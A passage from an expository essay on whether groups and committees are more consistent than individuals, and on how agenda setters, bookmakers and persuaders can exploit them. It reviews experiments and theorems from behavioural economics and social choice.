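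In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) calculate how often this would happen in a population with 30% Annas, 30% Bens and 40% Carlas. A random group of three avoids Carla's pattern only if it contains at least two Annas or at least two Bens. Each has a 21.6% chance of happening and they can't both happen, so the other 56.8% of groups choose like Carla. Voting therefore makes most groups inconsistent even though 60% of people are consistent. The reverse happens if 40% of people always play safe and the other 60% are split equally between the two inconsistent patterns, in which case 56.8% of groups are consistent.

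A trader can make money from a group with Carla's pattern. The clearest example uses a slightly different pair of choices, called a *common-ratio* pair, in which the second choice divides every chance of winning by the same number. Suppose a group prefers €10 for certain to an 80% chance of €14, but prefers a 20% chance of €14 to a 25% chance of €10. The group holds a ticket with a 25% chance of winning €10. For a small fee, the trader offers to change the prize to an 80% chance of €14. The group would then have a 20% chance of €14 overall, which it prefers, so it pays. If the ticket wins, the group would rather have €10 for certain, so it pays a second fee to change the prize back. If the ticket loses, the group has paid the first fee for nothing. Like the dean's candidate, the group could avoid these fees by thinking ahead.

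### Separating the vote from the conversation

Real groups also talk. Baillon and colleagues distinguish an *aggregation effect*, the change in a group's decision that comes from the voting rule alone, from a *communication effect*, the change that comes from discussion. They separated the two in an experiment with 156 students in Rotterdam, in groups of three. Everyone first chose alone. In the second stage, 21 groups discussed the choices and decided by majority, 18 had to agree unanimously, and the students in the other 13 still chose alone. In the third stage, everyone chose alone again.

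Baillon and colleagues could use the first-stage answers to calculate how each group would have voted without discussion. If the real group decided differently, the discussion had presumably changed somebody's mind. A change that lasted into the third stage also suggested this, because people were then choosing for themselves again and no voting rule applied.

In one kind of task, students chose between two lotteries that depended on the roll of a 20-sided die. The table lists each lottery's prizes from largest to smallest:

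| Number of faces | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €35 | €30 | €5 | €5 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €35 | €35 | €10 | €5 | €0 |

B *stochastically dominates* A, which means it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. With the prizes lined up like this, nobody would choose A. On the students' sheets, the two lotteries paid out on different faces of the die, so the students had to line up the prizes themselves. A looks better to someone who compares only the amounts, which are €35, €30 and €5 in A and €35, €10 and €5 in B. A trader who swapped his A for such a person's B could lose on a single roll but would gain 75 cents on average.

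Only about 40% of first-stage choices were for the better lottery. Among students who always chose alone, the figure rose to about 50% in the second stage and a little under 60% in the third. Groups improved faster, but only if somebody in the group argued from dominance, though without using the word. That happened in nearly 40% of groups, and their members still chose better when they were alone again. Groups in which nobody made the argument did no better than the students who had never talked. (Chance decided who sat in which group but not who would think of the argument, and in the majority groups, those who discussed it had already chosen differently in the first stage.)

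Baillon and colleagues credit part of the improvement to voting itself. This is puzzling, because if 40% of people are right about a question, a majority vote among three people is right only 35% of the time. Voting could still have helped overall if some questions were so much easier than others that most people got them right.

The Allais choices came out differently. In the common-ratio tasks, about half of the students' first-stage choices were consistent. If random groups of three had voted with those preferences, the results would have been as follows:

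| Pattern | Students alone | Groups of three, by vote alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 29% | 26% |
| Risky, risky | 22% | 17% |
| Safe, risky | 41% | 52% |
| Risky, safe | 8% | 5% |

As the arithmetic predicts, fewer real groups chose the safe option twice and more chose safe and then risky. Discussion hardly altered this, apart from a slight push towards risk under the unanimity rule, and the shift had disappeared by the third stage. In the tasks like Allais's €8 and €25, half of the first-stage choices were consistent, and groups were no more consistent than that. Most of the inconsistent students in those tasks chose the risky option first and the safe one second, the reverse of what Allais's critics and followers usually find.

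Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, tested pairs of people on common-ratio choices. Neither partner could outvote the other, so they had to talk until they agreed. Their joint choices showed almost the same pattern of inconsistency as individuals' choices. With one exception, the researchers found no sign that deciding in a pair made people more consistent afterwards.

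### When one member can prove the answer

Psychologists who study groups call a problem *intellective* if it has an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others, and *judgemental* if it doesn't. The dominance task is intellective, because anyone who lines up the prizes can show the rest why B is better. Whether Anna ought to like risk more is judgemental, because nobody can demonstrate the answer to her. On intellective problems, "truth wins" if one member with the right answer is enough to persuade the group. A group of three then fails only when all three members would have failed alone. If each member has an error rate of 30%, the group fails 2.7% of the time, compared with 21.6% if it votes.

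*Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2007) provides figures to compare with these benchmarks. Subjects drew cards from two sets of six, called Left and Right. In one of two equally likely states, Left had four black cards and two white ones, and Right had six black. In the other, Left had two black and four white, and Right had six white. Each subject first drew a card from Left, which earned nothing, and the computer put it back and shuffled. The subject then learned which colour would pay and drew one more card from either set.

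Suppose the first card was black and black is the winning colour. The chance that Right is all black is now 2/3, so Right wins with probability 6/9, while Left wins with probability 2/3 × 4/6 + 1/3 × 2/6, or 5/9. If the first card had the losing colour, Right wins with probability 3/9 and Left with 4/9. The best rule is therefore to switch to Right after a winning card and stay with Left after a losing one, which goes against most people's instincts.

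Overall, people deciding alone broke the rule 29.4% of the time, pairs 24.3% and groups of three 9.2%. The difference between individuals and pairs was not statistically significant. The last two columns of the table show what individuals' error rates would imply for groups of three if members erred independently.

| First card | Alone | Pairs | Threes | Threes, by vote alone | Threes, if truth always won |
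|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning colour | 18.8% | 15.4% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Losing colour | 39.9% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 35.1% | 6.4% |

After a card of the winning colour, a vote without discussion would account for most of what groups of three gained. After a card of the losing colour, a vote would have gained them very little, so most of the improvement must have come from discussion. But a member who chose correctly didn't always persuade the others. If they had, pairs would have erred only about 16% of the time after a losing card, half their actual rate. Many people who choose correctly here are probably guessing, so they have no argument to convince a partner with.

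Groups made almost no mistakes when Charness and colleagues gave them a stripped-down version of the problem. Subjects could bet on a nine-sided die showing 1 to 5 or on it showing 1 to 6, for the same prize. Nine of 104 individuals chose the worse bet, as did two of 66 pairs and none of the 21 groups of three.

Alan Blinder had watched a committee set interest rates as vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) had students, most from Princeton, do a simplified version of that job. The students adjusted the interest rate in a simulated economy to try to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. At some point in the first ten quarters, a lasting shock pushed unemployment up or down, and they had to spot it among random fluctuations. The same students played alone and in groups of five, in 20 sessions.

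Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average and individuals 85.3. Individuals' first change to the interest rate was in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for groups. Contrary to what Blinder and Morgan had expected, groups needed no more data before acting, and it made almost no difference whether they decided by majority or had to be unanimous. Once three or four members agreed, the others usually went along with them.

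If five people are each wrong 15.7% of the time and vote independently, the majority is wrong only 3% of the time. Blinder and Morgan's groups did much worse than that, probably because all five members were looking at the same figures. When random fluctuations looked like a shock, they misled everybody at once. An opponent who controls what evidence a committee sees can mislead all its members in the same way.

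Practice also explains part of the groups' lead, since half of the solo rounds came before anyone had played in a group. In a companion experiment, the same kind of groups guessed which colour had become more common in an urn. They were wrong 5 percentage points less often than individuals, but the gap fell to 2.9 points when Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds each of solo and group play.

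### When there is nothing to prove

On matters of judgement, groups mostly choose what their median member prefers. In *Group versus individual decision-making*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009) asked people to choose privately between a safer and a riskier lottery, then to choose again in groups of five. The group chose what its median member had chosen in 96% of cases, whether or not members could discuss the choice. Whenever more than 60% of individuals preferred one lottery, an even larger share of groups chose it.

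In 1961, James Stoner reported that groups take more risks than individuals, and psychologists later found other problems on which groups are more cautious. They proposed various theories about how being in a group affects people. According to Ambrus and colleagues, much of the difference could be simple arithmetic, because group decisions exaggerate whichever preference is already more common among the members.

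Discussion had a clearer effect in a second task, in which one player gave money to a group and the group decided how much to return. Without discussion, only the median member's wishes predicted the group's decision, but with discussion, the member one step more selfish than the median also had an influence. Discussion can also move a group's decision beyond what its median member wanted in other settings, such as when jurors set damages.

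*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed the research on whether groups are more or less biased than individuals and found no general pattern. Using a formal model of how groups combine their members' opinions, it concluded that there can't be a simple answer, because the result depends on the size of the group, where individual opinion starts, the strength and kind of individual bias and, above all, how the group reaches its decision.

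They distinguish three kinds of bias. A "sin of imprecision" is departing from a known standard, such as changing one's mind less than Bayes's rule requires. A "sin of commission" is using information one ought to ignore, such as a defendant's looks. A "sin of omission" is neglecting information one ought to use, such as how common something is in general.

Under the voting formula, whether a panel increases or reduces its members' bias depends on how likely they are to convict in the first place. Suppose that 50% of people would convict a handsome defendant and 60% would convict a plain one on the same evidence. Panels of three that simply vote will convict 50% and 64.8%, so the bias grows from 10 percentage points to almost 15. If the evidence is stronger, and individuals would convict 80% and 90%, panels will convict 89.6% and 97.2%, and the bias shrinks to less than 8 points. A lawyer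 relying on a client's looks therefore benefits more from them when the case is close.

The same voting rule can make a group worse at ignoring evidence it shouldn't consider but better at using evidence that its members neglect. Suppose the difference between the two cases were relevant evidence that people underweight. Voting would still widen a 10-point difference to 15 points in a close case, but this would bring the panel nearer to the right answer.

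### Groups and yesterday's result

Committees often make the same kind of decision repeatedly and learn how each one turned out. In *Groups, Group Members and Individuals*, Hart, Marciano and Winter (2017) gave students in Jerusalem 100 choices between two boxes. One box held a coin 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, but the students had to discover this. After each round they saw inside both boxes. Twenty-four students chose alone, and 60 voted in groups of three without talking, then saw how many members of their group had picked each box.

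The vote did not improve choices, as groups picked the better box 73% of the time and individuals 72%. But groups reacted more strongly to the latest result. They were more likely than individuals to change boxes after finding theirs empty, even when the earlier rounds had made it fairly clear which box was better.

Group members behaved differently from people who chose only for themselves, although a majority vote could produce such a pattern just by amplifying what its members would do alone. Members whose choice had won the vote reacted more strongly to an empty box than people who chose only for themselves. They reacted even more strongly when the vote had been two to one, which meant that either member of the majority could have reversed the result.

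Hart and colleagues suspected that people react more when they feel responsible for others. In a second experiment, they had 24 students each choose on behalf of a group, but these leaders weren't significantly more reactive than people choosing for themselves. Other students chose for themselves and saw what two others had picked, which made them change boxes less often. The cause is still unclear. If the finding holds, voting groups may be an easier target for an opponent who steers people through the timing of rewards, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did with individuals.

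### Teams as players

Chance determined the payoffs in these experiments, so no opponent stood to gain from anyone's mistakes. Games against other people are closer to the situations in which exploitation occurs.

In a common version of the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random should guess about 33. Someone who expects the others to work that out should guess 22, and so on down to 0, which is the equilibrium. The game therefore shows how many steps ahead people think, much like Crawford's level-k model. According to Charness and colleagues, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found in 2005 that groups learn this game faster than individuals.

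In a signalling game, one player has private information and the other tries to infer it from the first player's actions. For example, an established company might cut its prices to convince a potential competitor that its costs are too low to compete with. Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, compared individuals with teams of two in such games. Teams consistently played more strategically. In the harder games they beat the truth-wins benchmark, which assumes that a team solves a problem whenever at least one member would have solved it alone. This suggests that teams worked out things that neither member would have been likely to see alone.

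The biggest difference between individuals and teams appeared when the experimenters changed the payoffs and, with them, the equilibrium. Individuals then played less strategically than people new to the game, presumably because they were still following habits from the old version. Teams carried over what they had learned to the new version. This matters for exploitation because an opponent who changes the situation relies on people to keep doing what used to work.

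Teams also fail at some elementary strategic reasoning. A receiver in a signalling game should reject any explanation of the sender's move under which the move could only have hurt the sender. In *Equilibrium selection in signaling games with teams*, Cooper and Kagel (2009) showed that teams violate this principle. The researchers conclude that predicting how teams will play requires studying how they learn, because theories of perfect reasoning aren't enough.

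Charness and Sutter called their 2012 survey of this research *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, but self-interest may not always protect a group from exploitation. Most of the studies on cooperation and reciprocity that Ambrus and colleagues cite found that groups act more selfishly than individuals, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Hilbe and colleagues' students held out against an extortionate program partly because they would rather lose money than accept unfair terms, so a group that cares more about the money may give in sooner.

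Most of the experiments described here measure whether groups are consistent or accurate, and those with human opponents measure how strategically teams play. None of them directly shows how much a determined opponent could take from a group. To find out, an experimenter could repeat with committees what Dezfouli and colleagues did with individuals, by training an adversary on some groups' choices and then letting it play against new groups. It would also be worth letting the adversary take part in the groups' discussions. Baillon and colleagues' groups improved when one member made a convincing argument that happened to be correct, so an adversary might be able to mislead a group with a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

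## Can a committee be exploited when every member is consistent?

In the group of Anna, Ben and Carla, Carla's own choices were inconsistent. But a committee can contradict itself even if every member has a stable ranking. Suppose the wholesaler, Nina, and her partners Omar and Paul have to rent one of three warehouses:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
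| Paul | C | A | B |

Nina and Paul prefer A to B, Nina and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Paul prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no member's own preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

An *agenda setter* decides which options a committee votes on and in what order. In this committee, the option left out of the first vote always wins the second, so the agenda setter holds back the one she wants. To get C, she puts A against B first. Nina and Paul vote for A, so B drops out, and then Omar and Paul choose C over A. To get A, she would start with B against C, and to get B, with A against C.

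Cycles like this are fairly rare when the options are few and fixed. If three people rank three options at random, a cycle comes up in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6% of the time. An opponent who can add options doesn't have to wait for a cycle to arise by chance.

### A fee at every vote

Suppose the partners have already reserved warehouse A, and the letting agent charges £100 a head for each change to the reservation. He proposes three changes in turn:

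| Change | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | Omar and Paul | Nina |
| C to B | Nina and Omar | Paul |
| B to A | Nina and Paul | Omar |

If each partner thinks a better warehouse is worth more than £100, all three changes pass. The partners end up with the warehouse they started with and £300 less each. The agent has used the dean's money pump on a committee, and each partner voted for two of the three changes.

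All three would have been better off refusing every change, so they have a good reason to agree beforehand to do so. Without an agreement, stopping is harder for them than it was for the dean's candidate. After the first change, Paul has his favourite warehouse and wants to keep it, but Nina and Omar outvote him.

Some evidence suggests that committees notice such costs. In 1991, Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson charged every member of their laboratory committees a fixed fee whenever a proposal passed. Members became more reluctant to vote for changes, and some committees never left a starting point that was bad for everyone. This reluctance would protect them from the letting agent, but it also kept them from making improvements that were worth the fee.

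### From three warehouses to a whole map

Now suppose the partners can build a warehouse anywhere. They live in three villages, each 10 miles from the other two, and each partner wants the site as close to home as possible. For any site they choose, there is another that is closer to at least two of their homes, so some majority always wants to move.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey considered majority votes between options that differ in at least two respects, like points on a map, where each voter prefers the option closest to their own ideal point. He proved that unless one option beats or ties with every other, a series of votes can lead from any option to any other. An agenda setter could therefore take the partners from the middle of their triangle to a site 100 miles from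 all three villages.

An unbeaten point almost never exists. If the partners lived along a single road, the middle partner's home would be one, because it would beat every other site. With more voters spread over a map, their ideal points have to balance almost perfectly around a point for it to be unbeaten, and moving one voter's ideal point slightly can leave no point unbeaten.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences and pointed out that an agenda can lead a group to an outcome that everyone likes less than some other available option.

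It's easiest to see how this happens with money. Suppose the partners have £90 to share, and an outside agenda setter keeps whatever they don't allocate to themselves. She makes three proposals:

| | Nina | Omar | Paul | Agenda setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £30 | £30 | £30 | £0 |
| After the first vote | £31 | £31 | £0 | £28 |
| After the second vote | £32 | £0 | £1 | £57 |
| After the third vote | £0 | £1 | £2 | £87 |

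Each proposal gives two of the three partners at least £1, so every proposal passes. The proposer pays for those two votes by taking a large amount from whichever partner is in the minority. By the end, the three partners have £3 between them.

### What the agenda setter needs

McKelvey knew that his theorem rested on generous assumptions, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences. She must also be free to propose as many options as she likes, as far apart as she likes, and to have the existing arrangement enter the voting at the start. Members must vote for whichever of the two options they prefer, however slight the difference, without thinking about later votes or making pacts.

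British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last. The final vote is then between the status quo and one alternative, so the agenda setter can only get an outcome that a majority prefers to the status quo. If the partners are already renting warehouse A, she can get them to move to C but not to B. In the money example, she could take £28 at most.

Feld and colleagues also show that distance limits her. They use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line is any line across the map with no more than half of the voters on either side of it. The yolk marks the centre of the electorate and shrinks as the voters come closer to having an unbeaten point.

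A site that beats *x* can be farther from the yolk's centre than *x* is by at most twice the yolk's radius. In any given direction, the farthest site that can beat *x* is roughly the mirror image of *x* in a median line. That line passes within one radius of the yolk's centre, so reflecting the centre in it moves the centre by at most two radii. The mirror image of *x* is as far from the reflected centre as *x* is from the real one, so it can be at most two radii farther from the real centre than *x* is.

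For the three partners, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside their triangle, with a radius of about 2.9 miles. Each vote can move them at most 5.8 miles farther from the centre, so reaching a site 100 miles away from it takes at least 18 votes. If there were more voters and the yolk had a radius of 0.1 miles, it would take at least 500. The proposals would also have to jump from one side of the map to the other, and someone would probably notice.

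When nobody is steering a committee, its decisions don't stray very far. In the 1970s, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott ran 65 five-member committees that each had to choose a point on a blackboard. Any member could propose a point, and the majority decided when to stop. Each member was paid more the closer the result was to a point assigned to that member. When there was a point that no other could beat in a majority vote, the results clustered around it. When the experimenters moved one member's assigned point slightly, so that no unbeaten point existed, the results clustered in much the same way.

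Nobody controlled the agenda in those committees. Roger Kormendi and Plott later gave one of the five members the power to block proposals, and the results spread out along the line between the old stable point and that member's ideal. So in this experiment an agenda setter with a personal interest in the outcome pulled the committee towards their ideal, though not to just any point on the board.

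### The flying club

Plott also tried agenda control outside the laboratory. He and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to decide by majority vote, at a single meeting, which aircraft to own. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that preliminary discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

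The flying club had a few hundred possible fleets of aircraft to choose from, too many to vote on one by one, so its members voted on a series of questions that each ruled out some of the fleets. In *Agenda influence and its implications*, Levine and Plott (1977) recount how they designed the questions to lead to the fleet they wanted, which the club then chose.

This method can work without a voting cycle. In an invented club of 100 members, 40 want only small planes, 35 want a mixture and 25 want only large planes. Those who want one size have a mixture as their second choice, and those who want a mixture prefer all small planes to all large ones. A mixed fleet would beat small planes by 60 votes to 40 and large planes by 75 to 25, so it is the obvious choice.

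Someone who wants only small planes first asks whether all the planes should be the same size. If members give the answer that keeps their favourite fleet available, 65 of them say yes. That rules out the mixed fleet, and members then choose small planes over large ones by 75 votes to 25. If the first question had been whether to own any large planes, 60 members would have said yes and the mixed fleet would have won.

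The real flying club met only once, so nobody knows what it would have chosen with a different agenda. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory committees and paid each member according to which option the committee chose. They assumed that some people vote for the group of options that contains their favourite, others avoid the group that contains the one they like least, and the rest pick the group with the higher average payoff. They used this model to design agendas that would lead committees to particular options, and the committees usually chose those options.

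A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), concludes that these experiments leave "little doubt" that an agenda can be a major influence on a group's decision, but that this is clear only for committees whose members can hardly talk to each other. The flying club is a useful case because its members could talk, but it is only one case.

### Members who look ahead

One defence is to vote strategically, which means voting for whatever leads to the best final result. When the agenda setter puts A against B first so that C will win, Nina can see that voting for A would help C, her least favourite warehouse. If she votes for B instead, her second choice, it wins the first vote with Omar's support and then beats C.

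This spoils the plan only if the agenda setter didn't expect it. Here is what happens with each agenda if all three partners vote the same way, either myopically or strategically:

| First vote | Joins last | Winner if members are myopic | Winner if members are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

To get C from strategic members, she puts B against C first. She can still get any of the three warehouses if she knows whether the members vote strategically.

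Eckel and Holt (1989) studied a setting with this property in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*. Their subjects voted myopically at first and more strategically as they gained experience. Meeting repeatedly with the same preferences encouraged strategic voting more than public information about how many members held each set of preferences. A committee that meets every month to divide the same budget may therefore learn to look ahead, while a panel that meets once, like the flying club, may not have the chance.

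Other experiments also found mixed behaviour. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* contradicts the common assumption that strategic voting is found everywhere. In *Endogenous choice of amendment agendas*, three parties first chose an agenda and then voted on three policies. Strategic voting could explain 47% of voters' agenda choices and myopic voting 26%, even though everyone knew everyone else's preferences. This mixture makes an agenda setter's job harder, because the right agenda depends on which members vote strategically.

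Members could also punish an agenda setter who abuses her position. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of proposals, and in some sessions a chair controlled the order. The chairs arranged the order in their own favour, and the other members punished them only weakly. Members traded votes with each other, and chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did, so members benefited from staying on good terms with them.

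### When looking ahead doesn't help

If the agenda setter must announce the whole agenda in advance, strategic voting limits what she can get. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that she can't reach any option that the status quo *covers*. Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B.

In practice, a chair can often wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, found that this makes a large difference. One of their examples has four options, which the partners might rank like this:

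| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | Z | W | X | Y |
| Omar | X | Y | Z | W |
| Paul | Y | Z | W | X |

The agenda setter likes W best, then X, Y and Z. The partners start with Z, which all three prefer to W. If the agenda is fixed in advance and the partners vote strategically, the best she can get is X, because Z covers W.

Now give her three votes and let her choose each proposal as she goes. She proposes Y, then X, then W, and the partners reason backwards from the end:

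- At the third vote, they have X and she proposes W. Nina and Paul prefer W, so it passes.
- At the second vote, they have Y and she proposes X. If X passes, they will end up with W. If it fails, she will propose X again at the last vote, and it will pass then because Nina and Omar prefer it to Y. Nina and Paul would rather have W than X, so they vote for X now.
- At the first vote, they have Z and she proposes Y. If Y passes, they will end up with W. If it fails, she will have two votes left, which is enough to take them from Z through Y to X. Nina and Paul therefore vote for Y.

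Each vote is in effect a choice between W and X. Nina and Paul make the right choice each time, yet end up with something they both like less than Z, which they had at the start. They can't keep Z, because if it reached the last vote, the proposer would put Y against it, and Omar and Paul would vote for Y.

Ali and colleagues prove that the agenda setter always gets her favourite option if there are enough rounds and the options are *manipulable*. Options are manipulable if, for every option except her favourite, there is another that she and a majority both prefer. Almost all decisions with three or more separate dimensions have this property, and so do decisions about dividing money. The agenda setter can also create it by attaching payments to a proposal or combining it with unrelated issues. When money is involved and a simple majority decides, three rounds are enough. The partners who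 lost £87 in three votes would have lost it even if they had reasoned perfectly.

The theorem holds only if there is a final vote. Other economists have shown that an agenda setter has much less power if the committee can reopen the question indefinitely, because a later vote can undo what she has gained. Ali and colleagues conclude that she benefits from inventing excuses for a deadline. Their model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and that only the agenda setter can make proposals. If Nina could propose going back to Z after the last vote, all three partners would support her.

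### Two bettors with one purse

A group can also be inconsistent about facts. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver late, while Paul puts it at 40%. Each has consistent probabilities, and each may bet with the firm's money. A bookmaker offers to sell Omar a 65-cent bet that pays $1 if the delivery is late. Omar expects to gain 5 cents, so he buys it. The bookmaker then offers Paul 45 cents for the same bet. Paul thinks it is worth only 40 cents, so he sells.

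| | Delivery late | Delivery on time |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's purchase | +35 cents | −65 cents |
| Paul's sale | −55 cents | +45 cents |
| The firm | −20 cents | −20 cents |

The firm has paid 65 cents for a bet and sold it for 45. This is a Dutch book against the group, even though neither member alone is open to one. The bookmaker needs to know only that the members disagree and don't check with each other.

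The partners could require that both approve every bet. The firm would then pay no more than 40 cents and accept no less than 70, which prevents this loss but also any trade at a price in between. Alternatively, they could agree on a single figure, such as their average, 55 cents, and use it for both buying and selling.

Averaging is safe for bets on one event at one time, but it can fail when the partners learn something. Suppose a late delivery depends partly on whether there is a storm:

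| | Chance of a storm | Chance of a late delivery if there is a storm | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Paul | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 37% |

Before a storm, the firm's averages imply a 37/50, or 74%, chance of a late delivery if a storm occurs. After a storm, Omar will say 90% and Paul 10%, so the new average will be 50%. The earlier figure is higher because it gives more weight to Omar, who thinks a storm is more likely than Paul does.

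A bookmaker can use this to take 12 cents from the firm for certain. He sells it a $1 bet on late delivery for 74 cents, which he will cancel and refund in full if there is no storm. For 12 cents, he also sells it a bet that pays 24 cents if there is a storm. Both prices are fair by the firm's averages. If no storm comes, the firm loses the 12 cents it paid for the storm bet. If one comes, the firm gains 12 cents on the storm bet but loses 24 cents by selling the delivery bet back at the new price of 50 cents, so it is still down 12 cents.

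The partners could avoid this by treating their first set of averages as the firm's own opinion and updating it without asking each other again. But Paul would have to accept a price of 74 cents after a storm even though he thinks the bet is worth 10 cents.

### Patient and impatient members

Time creates a similar problem. A *discount factor* is the value today of £1 in the next period. Omar's is 0.5 and Paul's is 0.9, and they decide by averaging how much each of them values money at each date:

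| | Now | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Paul | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

If they can have £10 now or £14 in period one, the £14 is worth 14 × 0.70 = £9.80 to them, so they take the £10. If they can have £10 in period one or £14 in period two, the £10 is worth £7.00 and the £14 is worth £7.42, so they choose the £14. But when period one arrives, they face the original choice again and want the £10.

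Neither partner would change his mind like this. Omar always prefers the £10, and Paul the £14. Omar hardly cares about distant periods, so the group's plans for them mostly reflect Paul's wishes. But as each period arrives, Omar comes to care about it fully.

The partners are now as exploitable as Laibson and Yariv's borrower. If they were due £10 in period one, they would pay up to 42p now to swap it for £14 in period two, and then up to 20p more in period one to swap back.

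Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that this problem extends beyond averaging. If members discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time, unless it ignores unanimous wishes or lets one member dictate. They also showed that voting on whole streams of payments produces cycles.

In an experiment published a year earlier, Jackson and Yariv had people act as "social planners", choosing payments for others who discounted the future differently from one another. About three quarters of the planners favoured the present in the way Omar and Paul's average does, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Roughly a third behaved as if they simply added up the other people's benefits, while the rest also seemed to care how evenly these were distributed. But each planner decided alone on behalf of a group, so the experiment doesn't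 show what real groups do when they talk and vote.

Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon studied this in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (2013) and found almost the opposite. They recruited 60 people at the University of Rennes, put them in twelve groups of five and ran three sessions, four weeks apart. Each person named the sum at an earlier date that they would value as much as €100 later. The groups did the same for €500, to be shared equally. Each group held four straw polls, in which members saw one another's figures, and then a final vote in which the median became the group's decision.

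Individuals ignored the delay in 42% of their decisions, giving the earlier sum the same value as the later one, and groups did so in 81%. Denant-Boemont and colleagues compared decisions about the same dates made in different sessions. For individuals, the average ratio between these decisions differed from 1 by 2.0% in one comparison and 3.3% in the other, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. For groups, both differences were under 1%.

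Denant-Boemont and colleagues calculated what a planner would have chosen by combining the members' individual answers. Those choices were inconsistent, much as Jackson and Yariv would predict, so the groups' consistency didn't come from adding up preferences. It seems to have come from the straw polls. Members moved towards the highest figure on the screen, and the group's decision was more patient than the member's own in 54% of cases and less patient in only 8%. Denant-Boemont and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

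These groups were consistent mainly because they didn't discount the future, which is the easiest way to be consistent over time. With only twelve groups, the study could also have missed moderate inconsistencies. The final vote was on a single number, so the median member decided. If every member had used a constant discount factor, the same person would have been the median every time and the group could not have changed its mind. The theorem's difficulties come from combining preferences over more complicated plans.

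An opponent may find the bandwagon effect more useful than the group's patience. If members converge on the figure that is easiest to agree on, someone who can get a figure into the first straw poll has a good chance of moving the result.

### Persuading a majority with the truth

In all these examples, the members know what they are voting on. Someone who controls what they learn can exploit them even in a single vote, without lying.

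Suppose each partner runs one of the firm's three shops, and a salesman offers them a delivery contract. It will save two of the shops £1,000 each and cost the remaining shop £3,000. Which shop loses depends on the delivery route, and each is equally likely:

| Shop on the bad route | Nina | Omar | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina's | −£3,000 | +£1,000 | +£1,000 |
| Omar's | +£1,000 | −£3,000 | +£1,000 |
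| Paul's | +£1,000 | +£1,000 | −£3,000 |

If the partners don't know the route, each expects to lose a third of £1,000, or £333. All three vote against the contract.

The salesman then finds out the route and truthfully announces it. If it is bad for Nina's shop, Omar and Paul each gain £1,000 and outvote her. The other two likewise outvote Omar or Paul if the route is bad for his shop. The contract always passes, so before the announcement each partner can expect to lose £333. The information leaves all three worse off on average, though none of them would turn it down for a private decision.

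Voting strategically doesn't help here, because there is only one vote and each partner already votes in their own interest. Their votes are what Aumann calls act-rational, but the partners would have done better on average with a rule of rejecting every such contract, whatever the salesman told them.

In *Persuading Voters* (2016), Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara studied a politician who designs a public source of information, such as a pilot project or an inquiry, before anybody knows what it will show. If she needs only a majority, she can design it so that different findings win over different majorities. They proved that most voters can end up worse off than if she had provided no information.

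Their politician has to commit to publishing whatever the inquiry finds. Keith Schnakenberg showed in 2015 that an expert can have a similar effect just by talking, without commitment or proof. The salesman's announcement illustrates why voters might believe such an expert. Whichever shop he names, the other two partners will pass the contract, so he gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

If the partners required unanimity, the salesman would fail. The contract loses them £1,000 in total on any route, so whatever they believe about the route, at least one of them expects to lose money and will veto the contract. Unanimity would also have stopped the letting agent, because one partner opposed each of his changes. It would have stopped the agenda setter who took £87 too, because Paul would have vetoed her first proposal. Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which most voters would prefer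 unanimity or a larger required majority, because the politician then has to provide more useful information to win.

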